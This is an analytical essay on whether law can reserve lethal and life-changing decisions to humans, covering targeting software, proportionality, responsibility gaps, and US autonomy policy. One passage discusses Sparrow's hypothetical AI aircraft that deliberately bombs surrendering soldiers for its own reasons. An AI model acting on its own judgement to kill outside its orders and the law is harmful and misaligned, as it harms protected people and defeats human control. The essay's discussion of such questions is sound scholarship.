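# Whether law can keep moral judgement human in AI-driven military and economic decisions

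## Moral judgement, automated decisions and the kinds of legal limit

Armed forces, banks, employers and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide what happens to people. Some of this software proposes military targets. Some of it scores loan applicants, sorts job candidates or shuts people out of the platforms they work through, and firms also buy it to employ fewer staff. Some states, humanitarian organisations, churches and lawyers want binding law that keeps the morally serious part of such decisions with humans. Some opponents argue that existing law is enough, some that machines may come to judge better than people do, and others that lawmakers cannot write such a limit clearly enough, or soon enough, for it to bind anyone.

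### Moral judgement and prediction

Moral judgement, in this dispute, means weighing the reasons in a particular case, recognising the people whom the decision will affect, and answering for the result. Prediction and classification are narrower tasks. A prediction estimates what will happen, such as how likely a borrower is to default. A classification puts a case into a category, such as tank or truck, fraud or no fraud. Both can be wrong, and people can often check whether they were, but neither settles what to do. A bank that puts an applicant's risk of default at 20 per cent still has to decide whether to lend to her, and whether it is fair to count against her a debt that a former husband ran up in her name.

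Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In one, a commander receives a list of proposed targets that software has compiled from phone records, drone video and other surveillance. Each entry gives a name, a location, a score for how likely the person is to belong to the enemy's forces, and an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. The commander has to approve or reject each name, and more lists are coming. In the other, a ride-hailing platform's software matches a driver's recent trips to a pattern associated with fraud and automatically closes the account the driver relies on for a living. No employee reviews the case first, and the driver receives a standard message.

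In both cases the software produces a classification with a probability attached. The commander still faces the moral question of whether killing this man is worth what it will do to the family next door. Nobody asks whether the driver's odd trips had an innocent explanation, or whether loss of income is too harsh a response to a first offence. The platform's engineers made a judgement of a kind when they chose the score above which an account closes, but it was about drivers in general.

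The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have charged with protecting and assisting people in armed conflict, applies this distinction to military decisions in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks and may reduce harm to civilians, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. Some armed forces already work this way when assessing the civilian casualties that an attack would incidentally cause. A computer produces an estimate, which the commander treats as one source of information among others.

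### Recommending, acting under supervision, acting alone

The commander's list comes from a decision-support system, which is software that recommends a target, a score or an action and leaves the formal decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe how such software can produce a list by looking for correlations. If data on a man's daily habits resemble the data on people already under suspicion, the software marks him as a potential target. Armed forces can use decision support at almost every stage of an attack, from drawing up lists to assessing the damage afterwards.

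An autonomous weapon system is used only in carrying out an attack. Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Its user decides in general terms what to attack, where and for how long, for instance by choosing a type of vehicle, an area and a number of hours, and the weapon applies that description to whatever its sensors detect. Governments have provisionally agreed on a similar definition. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the working draft of a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

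A third kind of weapon, between these two, selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Blanchard and Bruun count it as autonomous because it can work without the operator. The same equipment can also move between categories. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. A law that defined autonomous weapons as a type of hardware would therefore be hard to apply to a Patriot battery.

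If an autonomous weapon system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. That person is therefore a safeguard only to the extent that they are willing to disbelieve the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, reduces that willingness. The ICRC considers the bias especially pronounced under stress and warns that an attacker who relies on the output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp".

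In civilian life, a loan officer who reads a credit score and then decides is also using decision support. Closing the driver's account is an automated decision, meaning one that software makes about a person without real human involvement. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every closure is not really involved, because they add nothing to the software's decision. Lawmakers often respond by requiring human oversight, a legal duty to have a person monitor, check or overrule an AI system.

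Officials and journalists tend to describe human involvement in automated decisions by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle of steps through which a system reaches and carries out a decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the 2012 definitions by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input or interaction.

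DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". One complaint is that which term applies depends on where one draws the loop. A motorist using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, but only on the loop for keeping speed and distance. The more serious complaint is that the terms set no minimum quality of involvement. The US Army's C-RAM gun automatically detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies the target in the short time before the gun fires. That operator is formally in the loop, but some writers would place the operator outside it. This complaint seems right, because the terms describe who can act and when, but don't ensure that anyone judges well. DiNapoli prefers "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force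 well enough to answer for it.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds commanders whatever equipment they use. As Khachatryan explains in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the principle of distinction requires them to direct attacks at combatants and military objectives. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This rule appears in Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. According to *The principle of proportionality*, a guide by the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, it is also customary law, which can bind states that never joined the Protocol.

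Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include giving warnings and, according to Diakonia, choosing the means and methods that will cause the least civilian harm. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, stresses that commanders must exhaust these steps before and during any weighing of harm against advantage. If one name on a commander's list belongs to a man at home in a block of flats, the commander must establish that he is a fighter, and then consider whether the attack could wait until he leaves the building or use a smaller bomb. If neither is feasible, the commander must decide whether the expected deaths among the man's neighbours are excessive.

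Software can supply much of what the commander needs to know about the man and the building, but whether the military advantage justifies the harm to the neighbours is a different kind of question. A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, discussed it in a 2000 report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The committee considered the extreme cases clear. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp because people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not protect an ammunition dump. Most cases fall in between, and these often require comparing what the report calls "unlike quantities and values".

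The committee listed the questions that the principle leaves unresolved: how to weigh military advantage against civilian injury, what to count, over what period and area to measure, and how far commanders must risk their own forces to spare civilians. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same values, and expected commanders to disagree with each other in close cases. It proposed using the judgement of the "reasonable military commander", since such commanders would agree that many attacks were clearly disproportionate.

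An estimate of civilian casualties cannot by itself settle whether an attack is proportionate, because casualties of roughly the same order have been judged excessive for one target and acceptable for another. The ICRC describes two such judgements in its report on a 2016 meeting of experts. In 2006, Israel's High Court of Justice gave the example of a sniper firing from his porch, whom soldiers may shoot at even if a civilian is harmed, though they may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by. In 2010, Germany's Federal Prosecutor General examined an attack on fuel tankers and high-level Taliban, and concluded that even dozens of expected civilian casualties would not have been out of proportion to the military advantage.

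The estimate also depends on earlier choices about what to count. The experts at the 2016 meeting considered an attack on a power station that supplies an enemy command post and the surrounding city. They generally agreed that the commander must consider power cuts to the hospital and the drinking-water plant. Opinions varied on heating, and in a separate discussion the experts split over whether post-traumatic stress disorder counts as "injury". Armed forces have standard methods for estimating collateral damage, but the ICRC records a warning from the meeting that the apparent precision of these methods does not justify disregarding expected harm that cannot be estimated precisely.

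Commanders and judges still need the figures. In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the tribunal's trial judges held that shelling an enemy leader's apartment in a mainly civilian area had created an excessive risk to civilians. The appeals judges overturned the judgment, objecting on this point that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings on casualties. An army could go further and fix a ratio in advance, setting how many civilian deaths it would accept for killing a junior fighter or a general, and have software apply it. Whoever chose the ratio would then have made the value judgement without seeing the case.

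In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test assumes that someone had information and used it. If an autonomous weapon picks a target that its user could not have foreseen, there may be no such person. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which one cannot fairly hold anyone responsible because a machine made the choice.

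### Decisions about a person and decisions about jobs

Some economic decisions determine whether an identifiable person gets a loan, an interview or a benefit, or keeps her job. When Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, he said he had heard "very troubling voices" about algorithms that can deny people healthcare, employment or security on the basis of prejudiced data, according to Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026). There is usually a file on such a decision, so the person affected can ask what the software found, correct a mistake and demand that an employee look again. Lawmakers can turn each of those requests into a right.

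A firm's decision to replace workers with machines is harder to regulate that way. An insurer might buy software to settle claims and close a department of forty clerks without using software to score any of them. The directors may have debated the plan for months, weighed the harm to the staff and approved it themselves, so a law that only required a human decision would change nothing. People who oppose the closure object to the outcome, or to the clerks' lack of a say in it. To influence such a choice, lawmakers need other tools, such as duties to consult the workforce, notice periods, severance pay or taxes. But the two kinds of decision can overlap. If the insurer keeps ten clerks and has software rank all forty to choose them, each of the forty is subject to an individual decision.

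### Rules and standards, binding and non-binding

A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves the answer to judgement in each case. A motorist can follow the speed limit without much thought, and a police officer can check it with a radar gun. But an officer who applies it strictly will fine a parent racing to hospital and ignore a motorist driving at 49 km/h in thick fog. A standard handles both cases better, but nobody knows for certain what it requires until a court has ruled.

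Proportionality is a standard. For the driver's case, lawmakers could write either a rule or a standard. "No platform may close an account until an employee has reviewed it" is a rule, and a platform could satisfy it by having an employee click a button without considering the case. The standard "Platforms must treat drivers fairly" would cover that kind of review too, but the platform, driver and court would then have to argue about what fairness requires.

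Whether a text is legally binding is a separate question from how precise it is. A treaty binds the states that join it, and a statute binds the people and firms it covers. Declarations, codes of conduct and most UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, though they can influence what states later accept as law. In December 2024 the General Assembly affirmed, in Resolution 79/239, that international humanitarian law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Khachatryan thinks such texts are necessary but observes that they "do not themselves restrain machines". Proportionality, by contrast, is binding even though it is vague. NATO conducted its 2011 campaign in Libya under a precise but non-binding policy of "zero expectation" of death or injury to civilians, which it stressed went beyond what the law required.

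Governments have not yet decided whether rules on autonomous weapons will be legally binding. They discuss the question mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts the text, adopted the report on its latest three years of work. The parties met in November to decide what should follow. Opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

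### Where the parties divide

People disagree about whether the judgement should stay human at all. Some argue that if software identified fighters with fewer mistakes than commanders make, a civilian nearby might well prefer the software. Others reply that a decision to kill requires someone who can recognise what it means and answer for it.

People who take the second view still have to show that law can express it precisely. A treaty could set a crude limit on how many names a commander may approve in an hour, or it could require adequate time for reflection and let governments decide what is adequate. Even under a precise duty, an official may approve whatever appears on the screen. Whether the official is actually exercising judgement is largely a question of fact, which experiments can help answer.

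Timing is also disputed. Lawyers call the lag between a technology's development and the law meant to govern it the pacing problem, and the CCW's experts will still be drafting in 2028. Another question is whether the powerful will comply. A platform may find it cheaper to pay fines than to employ reviewers, and the states that blocked treaty negotiations in November 2026 could stay out of any treaty that others conclude.

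## The case for reserving lethal and life-changing decisions to people by law

### Pope Leo's argument

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (teaching letter) of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, makes the case for reserving lethal and life-changing decisions to people in both war and the economy. In paragraph 198, which the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), he writes that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". On weapons, he concludes from this that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

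Leo would object even to a weapon that could tell fighters from civilians perfectly, because it would still only be calculating, so better engineering cannot refute his argument. But he owes an answer to the family of a civilian who dies because a soldier misread a scene that a machine would have read correctly, and the fact that the soldier had a conscience may not satisfy them.

In paragraph 200, Leo turns the claim into three requirements. A clear chain of responsibility must lead to a human being. Lethal force must stay under what the USCCB summary calls "self-aware, responsible human control", and nobody may delegate it to an automated process. Governments must also build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure. A commander who signs off a long list of names without reading it might meet the first requirement, since his signature shows who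 is responsible, but he would fail the second because he hasn't exercised control.

Leo also predicts that any technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" will make people readier to use force. According to the bishops, this could happen because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may come to think it has little to lose from war, and start one more easily. Historians could test this claim by studying the use of remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles, which also spare the attacker from seeing anyone.

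In paragraphs 102 to 106, Leo calls for legal frameworks and independent oversight of AI rather than leaving the matter to engineers' consciences. In paragraph 107, he holds that aligning AI with human values, which means building it to act as people would want, is not enough. His view of moral judgement suggests why. A well-aligned system might give the same answer as a conscientious person, but it would have no conscience, and nobody could hold it accountable for the result.

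His words "otherwise irreversible" extend the argument beyond killing, and he also makes proposals about employment. How far the argument applies to economic decisions depends on whether losing healthcare, work or security counts as irreversible, and on whether the reasons for not letting machines decide to kill still hold when nobody dies. Philosophers and lawyers have worked out several of those reasons in secular terms.

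### Whom to blame when a machine kills

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled their surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and nobody has confused the machine's orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI does it.

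Sparrow's argument has two premises. The first is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility, he writes, treats its enemies "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why, and without a responsible person there is nobody to prosecute. The second premise is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. Sparrow defends this premise by considering each candidate for responsibility in turn.

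He thinks the programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. The manufacturer may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers take on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Blaming the designers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

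Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts that comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does. The more autonomous the machine, the greater the risk of punishing an officer for a choice the officer didn't make.

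The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and on Sparrow's account we can punish only something that can suffer, in a way that would make us feel remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person whose destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so the army would lose its reason for building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's view of punishment and explores grounds on which punishing a robot could make sense.

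Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He calls a machine "autonomous" only if it acts on something like its own beliefs and desires and can revise them, but the usual definition includes much simpler devices. He says existing weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. If a commander releases a drone that strikes any vehicle matching a stored radar profile, and it hits a school bus, the commander cannot use Sparrow's argument to escape blame.

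*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects the argument as resting on an incoherent assumption. It is hard to see how a machine could make its own decision yet bear no responsibility for it. If the decision isn't really the machine's, it seems to belong to the people who built and sent it. Sparrow would answer with the example of child soldiers, who make choices but whom we do not hold fully responsible. But the law on child soldiers also suggests a way to avoid the responsibility gap. International criminal law treats recruiting young children to fight as a crime in itself, so a court can convict the recruiter without settling who is to blame for each shot. A treaty could likewise forbid commanders to deploy a weapon whose choices they cannot foresee, and a commander who broke it would be responsible for the decision to deploy.

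Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in a war, but propose a "blank check" in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This removes much of the unfairness, because a general who volunteers has little reason to object to being blamed. The general would also have a strong motive to test the weapon and keep it away from towns. The relatives would then know whom to blame, but not why their son died, because the general never considered him.

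Legal writers have proposed other ways to spread the burden. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, list relying on state responsibility, making commanders liable, and creating "war torts", a civil regime for harm that autonomous weapons cause. Any of these could get compensation to a victim's family, but none requires a person to weigh the killing before it happens, as Leo wants.

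Sparrow did not expect human approval to last as a remedy. Battles are getting faster, the radio link between operator and weapon is an obvious target, and an army that kept people in the loop would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Even a pilot with the final say may depend on a computer to tell friend from foe. If he is right, voluntary promises of human control will fail under pressure, and only a limit that binds all sides has much chance of lasting.

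### Dignity and the freedom not to shoot

Other writers object to machines killing people, regardless of who is held responsible. In a 2012 article, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice. Shany and Shereshevsky quote his conclusion that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." Some writers base their objection on the victim's dignity, arguing that a machine cannot understand or value the life it takes and so treats the person as an object.

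In a later article, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to that article, calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Cruise missiles and landmines do not understand anything either, and a sailor who launches a missile at a barracks fifty kilometres away never sees the men inside. If dying unseen degrades a person, the missile degrades those men too.

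Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that an officer chose the barracks. That seems right, but it changes the argument, which now depends on whether someone considered this target and much less on whether anyone or anything saw a face. The revised argument still counts against anti-personnel mines, which Sparrow condemns because nobody takes responsibility for who steps on them. It counts less against a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an empty desert for one afternoon to destroy tanks. Leo applies his remark about faces to any technology, so it is consistent but doesn't identify a problem specific to AI.

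Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued for keeping people involved because soldiers sometimes hold back when they see that a killing would be lawful but awful. If an army sets its machines to use all the force the law allows, they will kill people whom a soldier would have spared. Heyns called for a pause in the development of autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, and returned to the question in a 2017 article.

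Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on mercy, and deliberately assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better. International humanitarian law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so much of the mercy in war comes from people who choose not to attack when they lawfully could. Their main example is George Orwell, who saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench during the Spanish Civil War, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because he saw a man holding up his trousers as "visibly a fellow-creature".

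The two lawyers admit that if autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that could outweigh the value of human choice. They also admit that engineers might one day build a weapon that holds its fire in such cases, though they see few signs that any state plans to. A harder problem is that they value the mere possibility of a different outcome, even one that comes from "sheer whim". A weapon that spared one lawful target in fifty at random would preserve that possibility, but few people would call it humane. Orwell's restraint seems admirable because of what he saw in the man. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates can't see that in its targets, and a soldier who has just lost a friend may see it and shoot anyway. The argument is therefore strongest for fighting at close range, and even there it must account for soldiers who kill out of rage as well as those who show mercy.

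A soldier who refuses an unlawful order, by contrast, upholds the law. A general who wants to massacre prisoners needs many people to go along with it, and some may refuse, report it or warn the victims. With enough autonomous weapons, the general might need only a few technicians. Soldiers have often obeyed such orders, and programmers could program a weapon never to fire on a marked hospital. But whoever controls the software can remove that restriction from the whole fleet at once, whereas the general would have to persuade or frighten his soldiers one by one. The chance that soldiers will refuse seems a better reason for keeping people involved than the value of whim. It holds even if soldiers are no kinder than machines on average, as long as some of them sometimes refuse.

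### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought that most people's aversion to autonomous weapons was sound but that philosophers had defended it badly. They offered two better arguments. One is that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a procedure that gives the right answer when applied mechanically. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed programming the laws of war into weapons, but a programmer who tried this with proportionality would soon need a number for how much a bridge is worth in civilian lives. Any single number will be wrong for some bridges. The programmer can add exceptions, but someone has to recognise when an exception applies, and that takes the judgement the programmer was trying to replace.

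This argument is strongest against software that follows explicit rules. Developers train much of today's AI on examples instead, and it learns to respond to new cases that nobody wrote a rule for, much as a child learns what is rude. Language models can now discuss a moral dilemma at length and raise considerations that nobody listed for them. A defender of the argument can reply that producing the right words isn't the same as judging, perhaps because judging requires conscious experience. But then the argument depends on a claim about consciousness, and it hardly matters whether moral reasoning can be written as rules.

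The other argument of Purves and colleagues is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons, because it has none. Reasons might matter even when conduct is right. Many people would not want a soldier in the army who had joined because he hates the enemy's people and likes killing them, even if he was careful to fire only at lawful targets and had a spotless record. They might worry that he will break the rules one day, but some would object to him even if he never did.

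The objection to this soldier may not apply to a machine, though. He has bad reasons, whereas a machine that has no reasons is more like a missile, and few people mind that a missile has no motives. We can also ask about the motives of the people who sent it. And the laws of war mostly regulate conduct. A hateful soldier who fires only at lawful targets and takes every precaution commits no war crime, so it would be odd for a treaty to ban a machine for lacking a virtue that the law does not require of him. The argument gives people a reason to feel uneasy about autonomous weapons, but lawmakers would find it hard to use.

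### A right to a good machine decision

The most direct challenge to reserving decisions to people comes from civilian law. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looks at governments that use software to hand out benefits or decide who stays in jail before trial. He considers the usual justifications for a right to have a person decide and finds none of them good enough.

He first argues that software will often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He cites work by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes on people arrested for domestic violence. They found that machine-led decisions about whom to release could cut the share who offended again from 20 to 10 per cent. In 2018, officials replacing dangerous water pipes in Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool under pressure from residents. People then chose where to dig, and found defective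 pipes far less often.

Huq also discusses Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq disagrees with most readers, who take this as a reason to give everybody such an official. He argues that a single error does not show that the system was bad, and that adding human reviewers would probably produce more errors overall. He would rather spend the money on auditing and repairing the software, which would help everyone with the same problem, including people who would never have thought to complain.

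Huq is not persuaded by the argument from dignity either. A human decision can humiliate, as when a hurried official in a welfare office or a criminal court dislikes the person being judged, or other people are listening. A machine at least shows no contempt. A person might hope for mercy from a human, but by definition nobody has a right to mercy. He suggests that people would do better with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

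Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that showing people decide badly does not show that machines should replace them, because decisions about human beings involve "special emotional and moral considerations". Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it strange that lawmakers insist most on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in health care, transport and finance. Governments have mostly sided against her. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some version of the right, though their endorsement does not show that it protects anyone.

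Huq and Leo are closer than they look, because Huq would not give machines decisions "with ethical or normative components", and he notes that many questions courts settle have such components. He and Leo therefore disagree mainly about which decisions those are. In pre-trial release, for example, estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend is a prediction, but deciding how high that likelihood must be before the state may lock up someone who has not been convicted is a moral question. Someone must answer it before the software can sort defendants. Huq thinks it can be enough for officials and designers to settle such questions in advance, when they build the tool. On Leo's account of moral judgement this is not enough, because people who decide in advance have not recognised the particular defendant.

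Their reasons for the exclusion also differ. Huq's is technical. In 2020 he saw no prospect of machines handling ethical questions "in the foreseeable future". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that AI has changed dramatically since then. A limit that depends on what software cannot do may have to move every time the software improves, while Leo's limit would stay the same.

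Huq also concedes that a government might plausibly have a duty to keep humans involved in lethal drone strikes if doing so led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort. When a government no longer needs people to use one of its powers, that power becomes easier to use, and the government will probably use it more. This gives the argument about unlawful orders further support, because each person whose cooperation a government needs slows it down a little.

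### What carries over to loans and jobs

Some of these arguments are much weaker when nobody dies. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, the customer can sue the bank, and a court can order it to pay without finding anyone morally guilty, so there is little responsibility gap. Sparrow needed a guilty person because he thought an army owes that to the people it kills, and it is hard to argue that a bank owes the same to everyone it turns down. Motives also matter less. Few applicants care whether a loan officer approves them out of kindness or to meet a sales target, although they have good reason to care if she refuses them because of their race.

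The difficulty of codifying judgement applies almost fully to economic decisions. It is no easier to write software that judges whether it is fair to dismiss a warehouse worker who missed her targets in the month her father died than to write software that judges proportionality. The argument about cooperation also applies. A platform whose staff had to read each file before closing an account would close fewer accounts, and an employee might object to a purge of drivers who had joined a union. A manager who decides to overlook a lapse shows restraint similar to Orwell's. But leniency is more troubling in an office than on a battlefield, because the manager may show it mainly to people she likes, and the others can fairly complain of unequal treatment.

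A mistake that kills someone cannot be put right. Huq's preference for fixing the system over reviewing individual cases makes sense when the people the system has already failed can still get their benefits, but correcting a weapon's software does not help someone it has already killed. The law should therefore require a human decision before a weapon is used to kill. Human judgement on a refused loan can usually wait until an appeal, so employees need to review only the cases of customers who object.

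Dismissal falls between the two. A tribunal can order a firm to take a worker back and pay her lost wages, but if the case lasts a year, she may lose her home before it ends. On Leo's test, that makes the decision at least partly irreversible. A legislator who accepted the test would have reason to require that a person consider a dismissal before it takes effect, but consider most loan refusals only on appeal.

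## The case that existing law and flexible standards are enough

Governments that oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, as it covers rifles and bombers, and that whoever uses them must obey it.

### What the states say

Russia has defended existing law most firmly. In a 2019 working paper for the CCW's experts, it argued that existing humanitarian law fully applies to highly autonomous weapons and does not need modernising. In 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. Russia accepts that people should control such weapons, but it wants each state to choose how, and it does not think the control has to be direct.

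Israel argues that the people who design, test and launch a weapon make the decisions, not the weapon itself, and that the law already governs those people. India considers a binding treaty premature, and in December 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. But in the early Geneva talks India warned that the technology could make a side more willing to use force if it expected few casualties of its own. Pope Leo shares that fear but supports a binding treaty.

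The United States does not support a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. It prefers voluntary norms, and by November 2024 it had persuaded 58 states to endorse its Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI.

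Critics point out that these governments have an interest in the outcome. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists all four among the states that are investing heavily in such weapons and have consistently resisted a treaty. The rules they offer instead deserve close scrutiny for that reason, and the American ones are public and detailed.

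### How a weapon passes through Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current public version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 directive also does neither. It sets up a procedure for deciding which weapons the armed forces may build and use.

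The procedure starts by classifying the weapon. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself towards a ship the operator picked is semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So if a brigade sends a drone into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model it finds there, the drone is an autonomous weapon, even though the brigade chose the model and the valley.

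The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, if they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. They must also verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or ask for instructions. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review by then.

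Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials examine what the armed forces have demonstrated. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. The lawyers must have completed their full review. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or operating environment, it needs both approvals again.

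The testing rules also apply to weapons that do not need the senior review. Testers must try the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". After engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. But the directive defines minimising failure only as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

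The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver clause does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver. This partly addresses a complaint by Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted waivers limited and reviews made transparent. Human Rights Watch also objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in American drone strikes.

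Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the senior review is. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision clarified the process but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon disclosed little when reporters asked about reviews under the new version. Congress has ordered annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, which should at least show legislators what officials have approved.

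The directive is also only a policy, which the department can rewrite. In March 2026 Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo from that January had "apparently" removed the requirement of human judgement. On 26 March the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as in force, and dated the directive's latest revision to January 2023. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the updated version.

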